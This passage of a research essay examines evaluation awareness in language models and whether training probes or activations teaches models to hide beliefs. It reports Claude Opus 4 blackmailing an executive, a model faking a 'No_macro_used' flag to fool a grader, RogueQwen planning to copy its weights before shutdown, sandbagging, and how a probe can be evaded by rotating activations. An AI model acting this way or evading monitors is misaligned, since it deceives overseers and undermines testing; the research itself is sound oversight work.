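# Training a language model's internal beliefs about its situation, and the risk of hiding them

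## Situational beliefs, probes and the ways to train a belief

Developers test large language models before releasing them, but a test predicts later behaviour only if the model acts as it would in ordinary use. Current models can often tell a test from ordinary use. A model's situational beliefs are what it believes about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, who is watching, and what its outputs will cause. Some researchers propose training these beliefs directly, by targeting the numbers inside the model as well as the text it produces. The standing objection is that such training may teach a model to hide a belief rather than give it up. Most of the relevant experiments concern harmfulness, toxicity and honesty, so it is unclear how far their results apply to situational beliefs.

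A 2025 experiment shows why a model's belief about its situation matters. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested the company's model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated office where an executive was about to replace it and the model knew of the executive's affair. Researchers added a notice to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that the model was either in an evaluation or in real deployment and should first work out which. Across 500 runs, the model wrote that the scenario was real in 21.4% and that it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

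These rates rest on the model's own statements. Nobody set the belief from outside, so a run that was already heading for blackmail may, for the same reason, have been one in which the model wrote that the scenario was real. Anthropic itself cautions that written reasoning does not always match the process behind an answer. (Claude Opus 4 is also an old model by now; Anthropic has since run simulations of this kind on newer ones, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.)

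A later experiment set the belief from outside, or came close to doing so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, 0.0% when it stated that it was not, and 5.0% when it stated neither.

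### Encoding, reporting and acting

Evaluation awareness is the situational belief that the current input is a test, whether or not the model states it. A model may encode this belief, meaning that its internal activations differ systematically between tests and other inputs. It may also report the belief verbally, in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand, or act on it, as Claude Opus 4 seems to have done. Donnelly and colleagues built their model organism to distinguish these three. The section sign counts as an act and any remark about testing counts as a report, while the internal state behind both must be inferred.

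"Belief" here means a state that carries information about the model's situation and affects what the model writes or does. The term does not imply conviction or consciousness. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) rely on much the same notion in *Representation Engineering* when they distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, which an outsider can check against the facts. An honest model asserts what it thinks is true, so checking its honesty requires comparing its words with something inside the model.

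A model's belief about its situation need not be a single yes-or-no judgment. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI read the reasoning of the company's o3 model late in its training and found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. In one scenario about falsified logs, the model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same stretch of reasoning. Elsewhere it considered whether a monitor might catch a forbidden use of code, a concern that could arise in a test, in training or in real use. A model can therefore be alert to oversight without a settled view of which of these situations it is in, and a method that trains only its belief about whether it is being tested may leave that alertness unchanged.

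### Reading a belief from activations

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add to it. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, consists of a direction $w$ and a threshold $b$, and classifies an input as a test if $w \cdot h > b$, where $h$ is the activation.

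Finding a usable direction takes very little data. One writes pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", subtracts the activations within each pair, averages the differences and scales the result to length one:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})-h_\ell(x_i^{\text{real}})\right),\qquad \hat v_\ell=\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert},\qquad s_\ell(x)=\hat v_\ell\cdot h_\ell(x)$$

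Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to single pairs and to leave what shifts the same way in all of them. The score $s_\ell(x)$ of a new prompt is its projection, that is, how far its activation lies along the direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use this difference-of-means probe with 16 pairs. (They subtract the other way round, so a high score in their paper means deployment. Below, a high score always means a test.)

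The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Heidari and colleagues checked their probe on 100 prompts from WildChat, a log of real conversations, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. That makes 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.7 means the probe ranks 7,000 of them correctly. In each of the six models they tried, which have 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it did worse than guessing.

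In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 probes, one from each of six training sets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, and kept the best layer for each set. The six selected probes reached AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829. The researchers used the same questions to choose the layers and to calculate these scores, which probably inflates the scores a little. The controls are more reassuring. A probe built from simple contrasting prompts reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters.

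Besides length and punctuation, tests can share a layout, which a probe may track instead of the context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the layout of a prompt from its context. A probe trained in the standard way classed benchmark-style prompts as evaluations even when the context was deployment, and it missed evaluations in casual wording. A probe trained on paired prompts followed the context. If a probe's reading tracks layout, training against it may only teach the model to encode multiple-choice questions differently.

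A probe's reading is also only a correlation. To test whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers use steering, which adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h+\alpha \hat v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "test" and asked another model to rate, from 0 to 3, how much awareness of a test the resulting text showed. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, even though the probe's score had barely predicted which unsteered texts would mention testing.

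Nguyen and colleagues had less success using probe directions to change behaviour. They instructed a Llama model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a line about deployment to the user's prompt recovered 83%. A direction that detects a belief accurately can therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour when used for steering.

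### Ways to train a belief

Each method below rewards a proxy for the belief. Obfuscation occurs when training lowers a probe's reading without removing the belief or behaviour that the probe should track.

The simplest method trains the verbal report. The developer picks or edits a text $y$ that describes the situation in the wanted way, or leaves it unmentioned, and fine-tunes the model to produce it on prompt $x$:

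$$L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

with $\theta$ for the model's weights. This rewards writing the right words, whatever the activations encode. Donnelly and colleagues used a relative of it to make their organism taciturn. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, stripped the talk of testing from the organism's reasoning, and the researchers trained first on the edited versions and then on preference pairs, with the edited version preferred to the original. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, remarks that a prompt looked like a test question turned up in 43.0% of the base model's responses and 20.0% of the organism's, while the section sign appeared in 99.9%. Training can evidently pull a report away from an act. Whether the two would part unaided is another matter, because the same training also penalised answers to benchmark questions that lacked the sign.

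A probe loss works on the activations:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\, s(h_\theta(x))$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is whatever the developer would train on anyway and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the probe. Gradients flow through the probe into the model, so the training algorithm calculates how to change every weight to bring the reading down. A low reading is all that the added term rewards. In this form the loss has a constant target, since it asks for "not a test" on every input, including those that are tests. A truth-tracking target asks the reading to match the true situation. With $c=1$ for a test, $c=0$ otherwise, and $\sigma$ squeezing the score into the range from 0 to 1, it reads

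$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\left[c\log\sigma(s)+(1-c)\log(1-\sigma(s))\right]$$

and rewards a high reading on tests and a low one elsewhere. The labels $c$ have to come from somewhere, and the obvious source, the dataset a prompt belongs to, is shaky. As Donnelly and colleagues point out, ordinary users also test models, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

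For a full recipe one has to go to neighbouring properties. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models against probes for harmfulness and for dishonesty. With a single probe, its loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\left(0,\,1+z(h_t)\right)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta\right)$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the model's own fresh responses and $z$ is the probe's score, positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. Once $z$ has fallen to −1 the penalty vanishes. The raw score in the simpler formula has no such floor, and training could go on lowering it for ever. The other term is a KL anchor, a penalty that keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of the original model, here on ordinary benign exchanges. It restrains the outputs and only indirectly the activations, which leaves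 room for the same text to come from a different internal state.

As the model changes, the developer can leave the probe unchanged (a frozen probe), train it for a few more steps after each change to the model (an updated probe), or train it again from scratch on the activations of the current or finished model (a refit probe). The developer can also keep a held-out probe, which is used only to check the result of training.

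A linear probe constrains a single number computed from the activation. An activation target constrains the whole vector:

$$L=\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

It rewards closeness to a state that the developer has chosen, and the difficulty is to find one worth choosing. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues took it from the model itself. They ran the original model on the same text under two contrasting instructions, one calling for a trait and one for its opposite, and added a multiple of the difference to the original activation:

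$$h_{\text{target}}=h_{\text{orig}}(x)+\alpha\left(h_{\text{orig}}(x^+)-h_{\text{orig}}(x^-)\right)$$

Fine-tuning then moved the model towards that sum, which builds into the weights what steering would otherwise have to add on every run.

Circuit breakers, a method that followed a year later, specify only where an activation should not be. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$:

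$$L=c_s\max\left(0,\cos(h_\theta(x_s),h_{\text{orig}}(x_s))\right)+c_r\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)\rVert$$

The rerouting term reaches zero once the activation on harmful text is orthogonal to its original value. The other term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting term and ends with equal weight on both. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of attacks that try to extract harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Applied to a situational belief, this kind of loss would remove the existing representation without specifying a replacement.

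*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) later proved that the circuit-breaker loss is a special case of the triplet loss, a standard machine-learning loss that pulls some vectors together and pushes others apart. The paper also notes that a related method, RepBend, needs a margin or an early stop because its loss otherwise falls without limit.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses the version closest to the plain squared distance. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. The target is the activation that the original model produces on the same request without the misleading cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one training step. The model first runs on the clean prompt, and its activations are stored as fixed numbers.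 It then runs on the prompt with the cue, and its weights are adjusted to move its activations towards the stored ones.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by overwriting activations directly. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, copying the clean prompt's activations into every layer raised the rate of non-sycophantic answers from 49% to 86%, while copying them into one middle layer raised it only to 65%. In training, matching every token made the model's behaviour diverge, so they matched only the closing tokens that the two prompts share. They compared this with training the model to give the clean prompt's answer, without constraining its activations. That method did as well on sycophancy and better on jailbreaks, so training activations is not necessarily more effective than training outputs. For evaluation awareness, the natural analogue would pair a request with the same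 request plus signs of a test and train the model to represent both the same way, which amounts to a constant target.

A probe reward hands the reading to reinforcement learning, in which the model samples responses $y$ and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R_{\text{task}}(x,y)-\lambda\, s(x,y)\right]$$

The probe's score enters the reward as a number, with no gradient through the probe, so training rewards responses that happen to come with a low reading. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lists earlier uses against sycophancy, deception and hallucination, and a variant in which the probe's scores label which of two responses to prefer. For situational beliefs, the position of the reading matters a good deal. A model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so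 a score taken at the end of the prompt is the same for every response to that prompt and cannot favour one over another. The reward therefore has to use scores taken on the tokens that the model writes.

One can also alter the activations during training and keep the ordinary loss. The forum essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* counts this among the main ways to use a model's internals, next to probe losses and probe rewards. The alteration may be steering, or it may be ablation, which removes the component along a direction:

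$$h\leftarrow h-(\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v,\qquad L=L_{\text{task}}$$

In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), developers ablate the directions of unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without using them. The loss rewards only task performance. The essay argues that training favours the easiest solution. If the model can do well only by defeating the intervention, the intervention must be very robust, but if another solution is available, the intervention need only make the unwanted one less convenient. If developers ablate a "this is a test" direction, a model might learn behaviour that does not depend on that belief. It could still form the belief once the ablation is removed, so the method affects what the model acts on more than what it encodes.

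Training on documents, finally, uses neither a probe nor a target. The developer writes texts in which some claim about the model or its circumstances is true, and fine-tunes the model to predict them token by token:

$$L=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(d_t\mid d_{<t})$$

Training on synthetic documents rewards a model for predicting a world in which a claim holds, in the hope that the model will apply the claim to itself. Donnelly and colleagues used this method to train a model organism to print a section sign whenever it believes it is under evaluation. They invented a company, Guild AI, whose X100 models behave this way, and drew 11 key facts from a description of that world. GPT-4.1 turned these facts into 164,470 documents, about 90 million tokens. The documents taught the rule but left the model to judge which prompts are tests, and it applied the rule unevenly. With a system prompt that named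 the trained model as an X100 model, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, but in only 0.2% on a set of simulated office scenarios in the style of Anthropic's. Stating outright that the office scenarios were an evaluation raised that figure only to 0.4%.

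## The case for training the belief rather than the report

A model can behave well throughout its safety training for quite different reasons. It may have acquired good dispositions, or it may recognise the training scenarios as tests and behave well only in tests. Suppose that model A is of one kind and model B of the other, and that both write the same text on every prompt $x$ in the training set $D$. Any loss that scores only text then treats them alike:

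$$p_A(y\mid x)=p_B(y\mid x)\ \text{ for all } x\in D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_{\text{output}}(A)=L_{\text{output}}(B)$$

A model that no longer believes a prompt is a test can write the same reasoning as one that still believes it but has stopped saying so. The case for training the internal representation is that a loss term using activations can distinguish the two models, provided that their activations differ in a way a probe can detect.

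Anthropic has observed behaviour that output training could reward by mistake. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training episode in which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used a macro anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Nothing in its written output explained why. The researchers read its activations with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. One turns an activation into a short text, the other rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. The texts described a grader that would check the work, and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it. If the trick had fooled a grader, output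 training would have reinforced it.

Such texts often contain invented details, so the researchers rely more on themes that recur across many tokens than on single claims. Asking the model directly also has problems. *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, a poster by Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues on their probe experiments, points out that the question itself adds a signal about the situation, and that direct questions may stop working on more advanced models.

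### Nanda's argument: all training optimises a proxy

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made the general argument in February 2026 in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Developers have to train models to behave well even when nobody can specify exactly what good behaviour looks like, and some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals than its text. His examples are whether the model did something for the right reasons, and whether it acted as it did only because it knew it was being trained or watched.

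Nanda adds that all training optimises a model against some proxy for the desired behaviour. Human ratings are one such proxy, and a model can learn to earn high ratings without being right. By current convention, developers train freely on outputs, avoid training on written reasoning and mostly ignore activations. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. He thinks the choice depends on facts that researchers do not yet have, such as how easily a model learns to evade a probe it is trained against.

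He uses the difference between answers and reasoning as a precedent. Experiments found that training affects the two very differently, although both are text that the model produces and one would expect similar effects. Intuitions about how training affects activations may also be wrong, in either direction.

Nanda argues only for doing the research. He says he does not know whether using internals to train frontier models would be net positive, or whether it would achieve anything that existing methods cannot. His critics mainly object that developers need interpretability tools to check the finished model, and that training on a tool makes it unreliable for checking. Nanda replies, in part, that these tools are not yet proven as checks. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models,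 as experimental. That reply is somewhat weaker now, because there is newer evidence that such tools can help check models, and developers lose more by training on a tool if it is useful for checking. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described how their method had helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The method's output suggested a fault in the training data, which the researchers then found.

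The argument about models A and B also applies to probes. Two models with the same text and the same probe readings have the same loss, even if one still holds the belief in a form that the probe misses. Adding a probe to the loss therefore helps only if a misleading reading is harder for training to produce than a misleading statement. Nanda's appeal to proxies cannot settle whether that is the case, since it applies equally to internals and outputs.

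Nanda's question, "Did it act well only because it thought someone was watching?", is about what the model would have done without that belief. A probe for evaluation awareness detects whether the belief is present, not whether it affects behaviour. A model can correctly recognise a test and behave exactly as it would anywhere else, and penalising the probe's reading would penalise that model as heavily as one that behaves well only in tests. Answering the question requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without the belief while everything else stays the same. Steering can provide such a comparison, at least in principle, so access to a model's internals may be more useful for changing them and observing the result than for scoring them.

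Steven Byrnes defends a narrower position in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He starts from human compassion. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so in his account the brain's reward system uses information from a person's beliefs. People do not generally escape the distress by ceasing to know about the suffering, which Byrnes attributes to how the brain learns. Rewards change what a person wants, while beliefs change mainly through success or failure at prediction, so the reward does not directly rewrite the beliefs it depends on.

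Language models have no such separation, and Byrnes considers the straightforward version of this training on them "almost definitely a very bad idea". His defence also fits situational beliefs poorly, because it only covers training that uses a reading of "this is a test" to change what the model does while leaving the belief itself alone, and a probe loss on evaluation awareness is meant to change the belief. Byrnes acknowledges in a later footnote that even in the brain-like design, rewards would strengthen a deceptive plan that happened not to set off the detector.

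### Do models hold beliefs that they do not report?

Training the belief is useful only if reports are a poor guide to it. Heidari and colleagues found that their probe could distinguish tests from real conversations in all six of their models, but that the models rarely mentioned being tested. They sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, and GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because it thinks it is under evaluation). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of responses scored 0, depending on the model.

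A stricter or looser judge could change these rates a lot. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for a score from 0 to 100 with little guidance, it gave a positive score to 57% to 67% of responses from the post-trained Olmo models, compared with 3% to 6% under the original instructions. The researchers read 80 responses that the original judge had scored 0 and the looser one had scored 75 or more. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role the prompt had assigned the model, such as a spokesperson who must stick to a story. The low rates therefore look roughly right, although the researchers did not compare either judge with human raters.

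Heidari and colleagues also checked whether models mentioned a test on the prompts where the probe's readings were most test-like. The rank correlation between readings and mentions stayed below 0.19 in every model, even at the layer where it was highest. In four of the six models, random directions had a higher peak correlation than the probe. The probe did better only in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). Taking the reading at the end of the response, after the model had written any remark about testing, did not help.

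The correlation does not show that these models believe they are in a test and keep quiet about it. All 1,000 prompts came from MASK, so all of them were tests. The probe's AUROC measures how well it separates tests from ordinary conversations, whereas the correlation compares tests with one another. If a model took every MASK prompt for a test, the remaining differences in the probe's reading would reflect something else, and there would be no reason to expect them to predict when the model says it is being tested.

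The shortage of remarks also limits how high the correlation could have gone. If a share $p$ of responses has a positive score, and one treats all positive scores as equal, even a probe that ranked every one of those responses above all the others would reach only about

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For Qwen3-32B, where $p$ is 5.3%, the maximum correlation is 0.39, so the observed 0.188 is nearly half of it. For Nemotron3-49B, where $p$ is 0.17%, the maximum is 0.07, so the correlation had to be close to zero whatever the probe detected. The comparison with random directions is more informative because the same limit applies to them. It shows that this probe is little use for predicting which tests a model will remark on, but not whether the models hold a belief that they do not report.

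Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more direct evidence of unreported beliefs when they ran Claude Opus 4.6 through a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The model declined to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it, and never mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

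A single transcript of this kind proves little, because nobody can observe the model's true belief. The researchers therefore varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief. They compared evaluations with real traffic, edited scenarios to make them more realistic, and steered the model's evaluation awareness. The autoencoder's measure moved in the expected direction each time, even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned testing. It flagged two of 50 internal transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. However, the threshold was low. A transcript counted as showing awareness if the autoencoder's description at any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test, so a passing suspicion would have been enough.

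Anthropic's own training may have widened the gap between belief and report. The forum survey *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the company accidentally trained against written reasoning in about 7.8% of episodes for both Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. It also cites the Mythos system card, which found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in behavioural audits, mostly unmentioned in the text. The survey's author suspects that the accident taught the models to clean up their reasoning. That is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing each model with the same model trained without the error.

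### Training models to stop mentioning tests

A 2026 experiment deliberately did to two model organisms what Anthropic had done by accident. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda had built one of them from a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. It adds type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a function accepts and returns) to Python code when it believes it is being evaluated. To build it, they fine-tuned the model on about 116 million tokens of invented documents that described this habit and described a company called Wood Labs as an evaluator of models. They then trained it for four rounds on its own type-hinted answers in test settings.

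The other organism, RogueQwen, is a version of Qwen3-32B with a hidden persona whose goal is its own survival. Whenever the model suspects it is being tested, it hides this persona behind extreme sycophancy. Its makers have not published how they built it.

The experimenters trained the organisms not to mention their situation. They gave each organism everyday requests with a notice that this was an evaluation, deleted the sentences in its reasoning that discussed being tested or deployed, and trained it to prefer the edited reasoning to the original. About 500 such pairs were enough for each organism. The loss covered only the reasoning. The experimenters discarded pairs that touched on the behaviours they meant to measure, which meant pairs involving coding for the Nemotron organism and pairs with any reference to sycophancy for RogueQwen. They then tested the organisms with different signs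 of evaluation, such as the name Wood Labs or the announcement of an alignment audit.

| | Nemotron organism | RogueQwen, after two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of being tested, in tests | 22% → about 0% | 99% → 67% |
| Test-only behaviour, in tests | type hints 14% → 3% | sycophancy stayed at about 86–89% |
| Same behaviour, without signs of a test | 6% → 1% | 10% → 29% |
| Responses cut off before completion | about 3% → 17% | 0.2% → 12.2% |

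In the Nemotron organism, the behaviour mostly disappeared along with the remarks. The gap in type-hint use between tests and other prompts shrank from eight percentage points to two. RogueQwen's answers stayed much the same, even though its reasoning changed. When its reasoning treated a scenario as real, it gave a sycophantic answer in 19% of cases before training and in 69% afterwards. In one example, the trained model learns that it will soon be shut down, plans in its reasoning to copy its weights to a safer place, and then writes a gushing reply saying it is perfectly content. Statements of misaligned intent, like that plan, rose from 8% to 25% of responses in tests, although the training pairs gave no signal for or against them.

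The experimenters attribute the difference to how RogueQwen's makers trained it. In a late round of fine-tuning, they removed the reasoning from half of the examples about evaluation, which taught the model to respond sycophantically to signs of a test without thinking first. A check on the original organisms supports this explanation. With reasoning switched off, RogueQwen remained sycophantic in nearly 100% of tests, whereas the Nemotron organism used type hints no more often in tests than elsewhere. The Nemotron organism's behaviour seems to have depended on its written reasoning, so training could change it through that reasoning, while RogueQwen's had become more automatic.

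Two organisms are a narrow basis for this explanation, since they also differ in base model, behaviour and which signs of a test they respond to. The training damaged both, as the share of unfinished responses shows. The experimenters do not claim that either organism resembles a frontier model. RogueQwen's reflex was built in deliberately, and the clean result in the Nemotron organism may depend just as much on how it was built. The experimenters also advise against using this kind of training on new models.

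The Nemotron organism is a partial counterexample to the case for internal training, because training the report was enough to remove the behaviour. Training the report failed in RogueQwen, but training the belief might have failed there too. If signs of a test trigger sycophancy without involving the model's representation of "this is a test", changing that representation will not stop the sycophancy. The experimenters measured only text, so nobody knows whether the belief changed in either organism.

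Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did measure activations. They too worked with model organisms that use type hints in tests, one built on Nemotron and a smaller one on Qwen3.5. They had the organisms regenerate the relevant parts of their reasoning until a detector found no mention of evaluation, rather than training them to stop mentioning it. The Nemotron organism still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than elsewhere, and the Qwen organism 65.3 points more often. Linear probes fitted on prompts unrelated to coding could still distinguish tests from other contexts using the activations on the cleaned-up responses, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

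Resampling can remove a model's remarks while the internal distinction and the behaviour remain. But preference training, unlike resampling, changes the weights. In the training experiment, the gap in the Nemotron organism's behaviour nearly closed, which suggests that preference training altered more than the wording. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different prompts and the original gap was small.

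### Steering shows that a belief can drive behaviour

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda used steering to test whether evaluation awareness drives behaviour. When they added a vector to their type-hint organism's activations, the organism acted as if it were deployed. Heidari and colleagues later reused the paper's prompt pairs to build their probe.

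This result is persuasive because Hua and colleagues took the vector from the original model, before any of the training that created the organism. A vector from the finished organism might have encoded "write type hints", and subtracting it would then suppress the habit without affecting any belief. The original model had not yet learned to respond to tests with type hints, so the vector must have acted on something the model already had, probably its representation of being evaluated.

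Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar effect for another situational belief, the model's expectation of what its answer will lead to. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the autoencoder's description of one activation, at the end of that line of code, and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at that single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers or specify an answer, so it seems to have changed the answer by changing what the model expected. However, the researchers say the model's behaviour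 on this prompt is brittle.

Heidari and colleagues' steering results are more mixed. Steering towards "test" raised the awareness rating most in Qwen3-8B and least in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and the model returned empty responses at some settings. Steering in the opposite direction did not reliably lower the rating, which is unsurprising because the average without steering was between 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale that goes up to 3. The experiment therefore shows that steering can induce talk of testing, but a developer who wants to remove evaluation awareness needs evidence that steering can reduce it.

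A direction that changes behaviour may also represent something other than the belief. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual test-versus-deployment direction of a model organism into a part that reflects the context and a part that reflects the choice of action. Steering with a context direction made the organism behave more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in how much it said about tests. This supports the view that awareness can affect behaviour without being reported. The paper also reports tests of nine ways of finding a steering direction in the open model Kimi-K2.5. Of the four taken from Anthropic's reports on its Claude models, only the one based on the contrast between fictional and real situations worked on Kimi, and that direction also changed how harmful the model's behaviour was. A developer who trained on it would be training harmfulness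 and awareness together, and could not tell from the behaviour which of them had changed.

Another direction, derived from prompts that nudge the model to consider whether it is being evaluated, raised and lowered awareness but reduced harm at every strength. If harmful behaviour depended only on whether the model believes it is in a test, harm should have risen as awareness fell. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that pattern in work at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, where removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and injecting it made such behaviour rarer. The two findings need not conflict, since they concern different models and interventions, but a developer has to check what each direction controls in each model.

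### From steering to training

Even if steering along a direction changes a model's behaviour, training on that direction may not make the change permanent, because training changes the weights and steering does not. When a model is steered, its later layers process the altered activation with their original weights. Training can instead lead the earlier layers to encode the belief in another form and the later layers to decode it from that form.

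A simplified network makes this precise. Let one layer produce the activation $h$, and let the next layer multiply it by a matrix $W$. Now apply a rotation $R$ to the activation and the reverse rotation to the matrix, so that $h'=Rh$ and $W'=WR^{\top}$. The next layer computes exactly what it did before, but a frozen probe with direction $\hat v$ gives a different reading:

$$W'h'=WR^{\top}Rh=Wh,\qquad \hat v\cdot h'=(R^{\top}\hat v)\cdot h$$

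The probe now measures whatever used to lie along $R^{\top}\hat v$, and the rotation can be chosen so that this direction carries no information about tests. The information is still in the activation, and the next layer still uses it. A KL anchor does not prevent this, because the output probabilities do not change. Steering along $\hat v$ would have worked well in the original network but would no longer have the same effect in the rotated one.

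The example shows that such a solution exists, but not how often training finds it. In a real model, many layers write to and read from the same activations, and all of them would have to change together. Training might more easily remove the belief or stop the model from acting on it. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens.

Some findings suggest that the relevant direction is fairly stable. Hua and colleagues' vector still worked after the extensive training that turned the original model into an organism. Heidari and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of their probe's direction across the stages of Olmo's training, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Between the original pretrained model and the first round of fine-tuning, it was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Across all later stages, it was at least 0.998. But none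 of this training rewarded changing the direction, as a probe loss does, so these results are only weak evidence that the direction would remain stable under a probe loss.

Steering is more useful for ruling directions out. For example, steering along Nguyen and colleagues' probe directions barely changed their Llama model's behaviour. The easiest way for training to reduce a probe loss on such a direction would probably leave the behaviour unchanged, because the behaviour barely depends on what the probe measures. A failed steering test is not conclusive, because a model may store a belief across several layers, so that changing a single layer has little effect. Still, a developer choosing a direction for training would do well to start with those that pass a steering test.

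A developer who only wants to learn how a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested may not need to train the belief, because they can steer the model during the test and release it unchanged. However, *where we are on evaluation awareness* raises the possibility that steering suppresses only the model's remarks about testing and leaves its recognition of the test in place. Training on the same direction would then have the same problem and make it permanent.

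Changing the belief does not by itself improve a model's conduct. With a constant target of "this is not a test", a successfully trained model would act in tests as it does in real use, even if it behaves badly there. With a truth-tracking target, the model would recognise tests correctly and could still behave better in them than in real use. A constant target of "this is a test" might improve conduct if Hobbhahn's finding holds generally, but the good conduct would then depend on a belief that is false in ordinary use, where the model would have many chances to correct it.

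A constant target is more promising as preparation for other training. A model that believes its training scenarios are real will show in them how it behaves when it thinks its actions have consequences, and ordinary training on outputs can then correct that behaviour. Of the two models described at the start, B would no longer write the same text as A, so a loss on text alone could distinguish them. This works only if the belief has changed. If B has only learned to represent being tested in a form the probe misses, it will keep behaving well in training, and the probe's low reading will seem to confirm that B is sincere.

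## The case for keeping internal readings out of training

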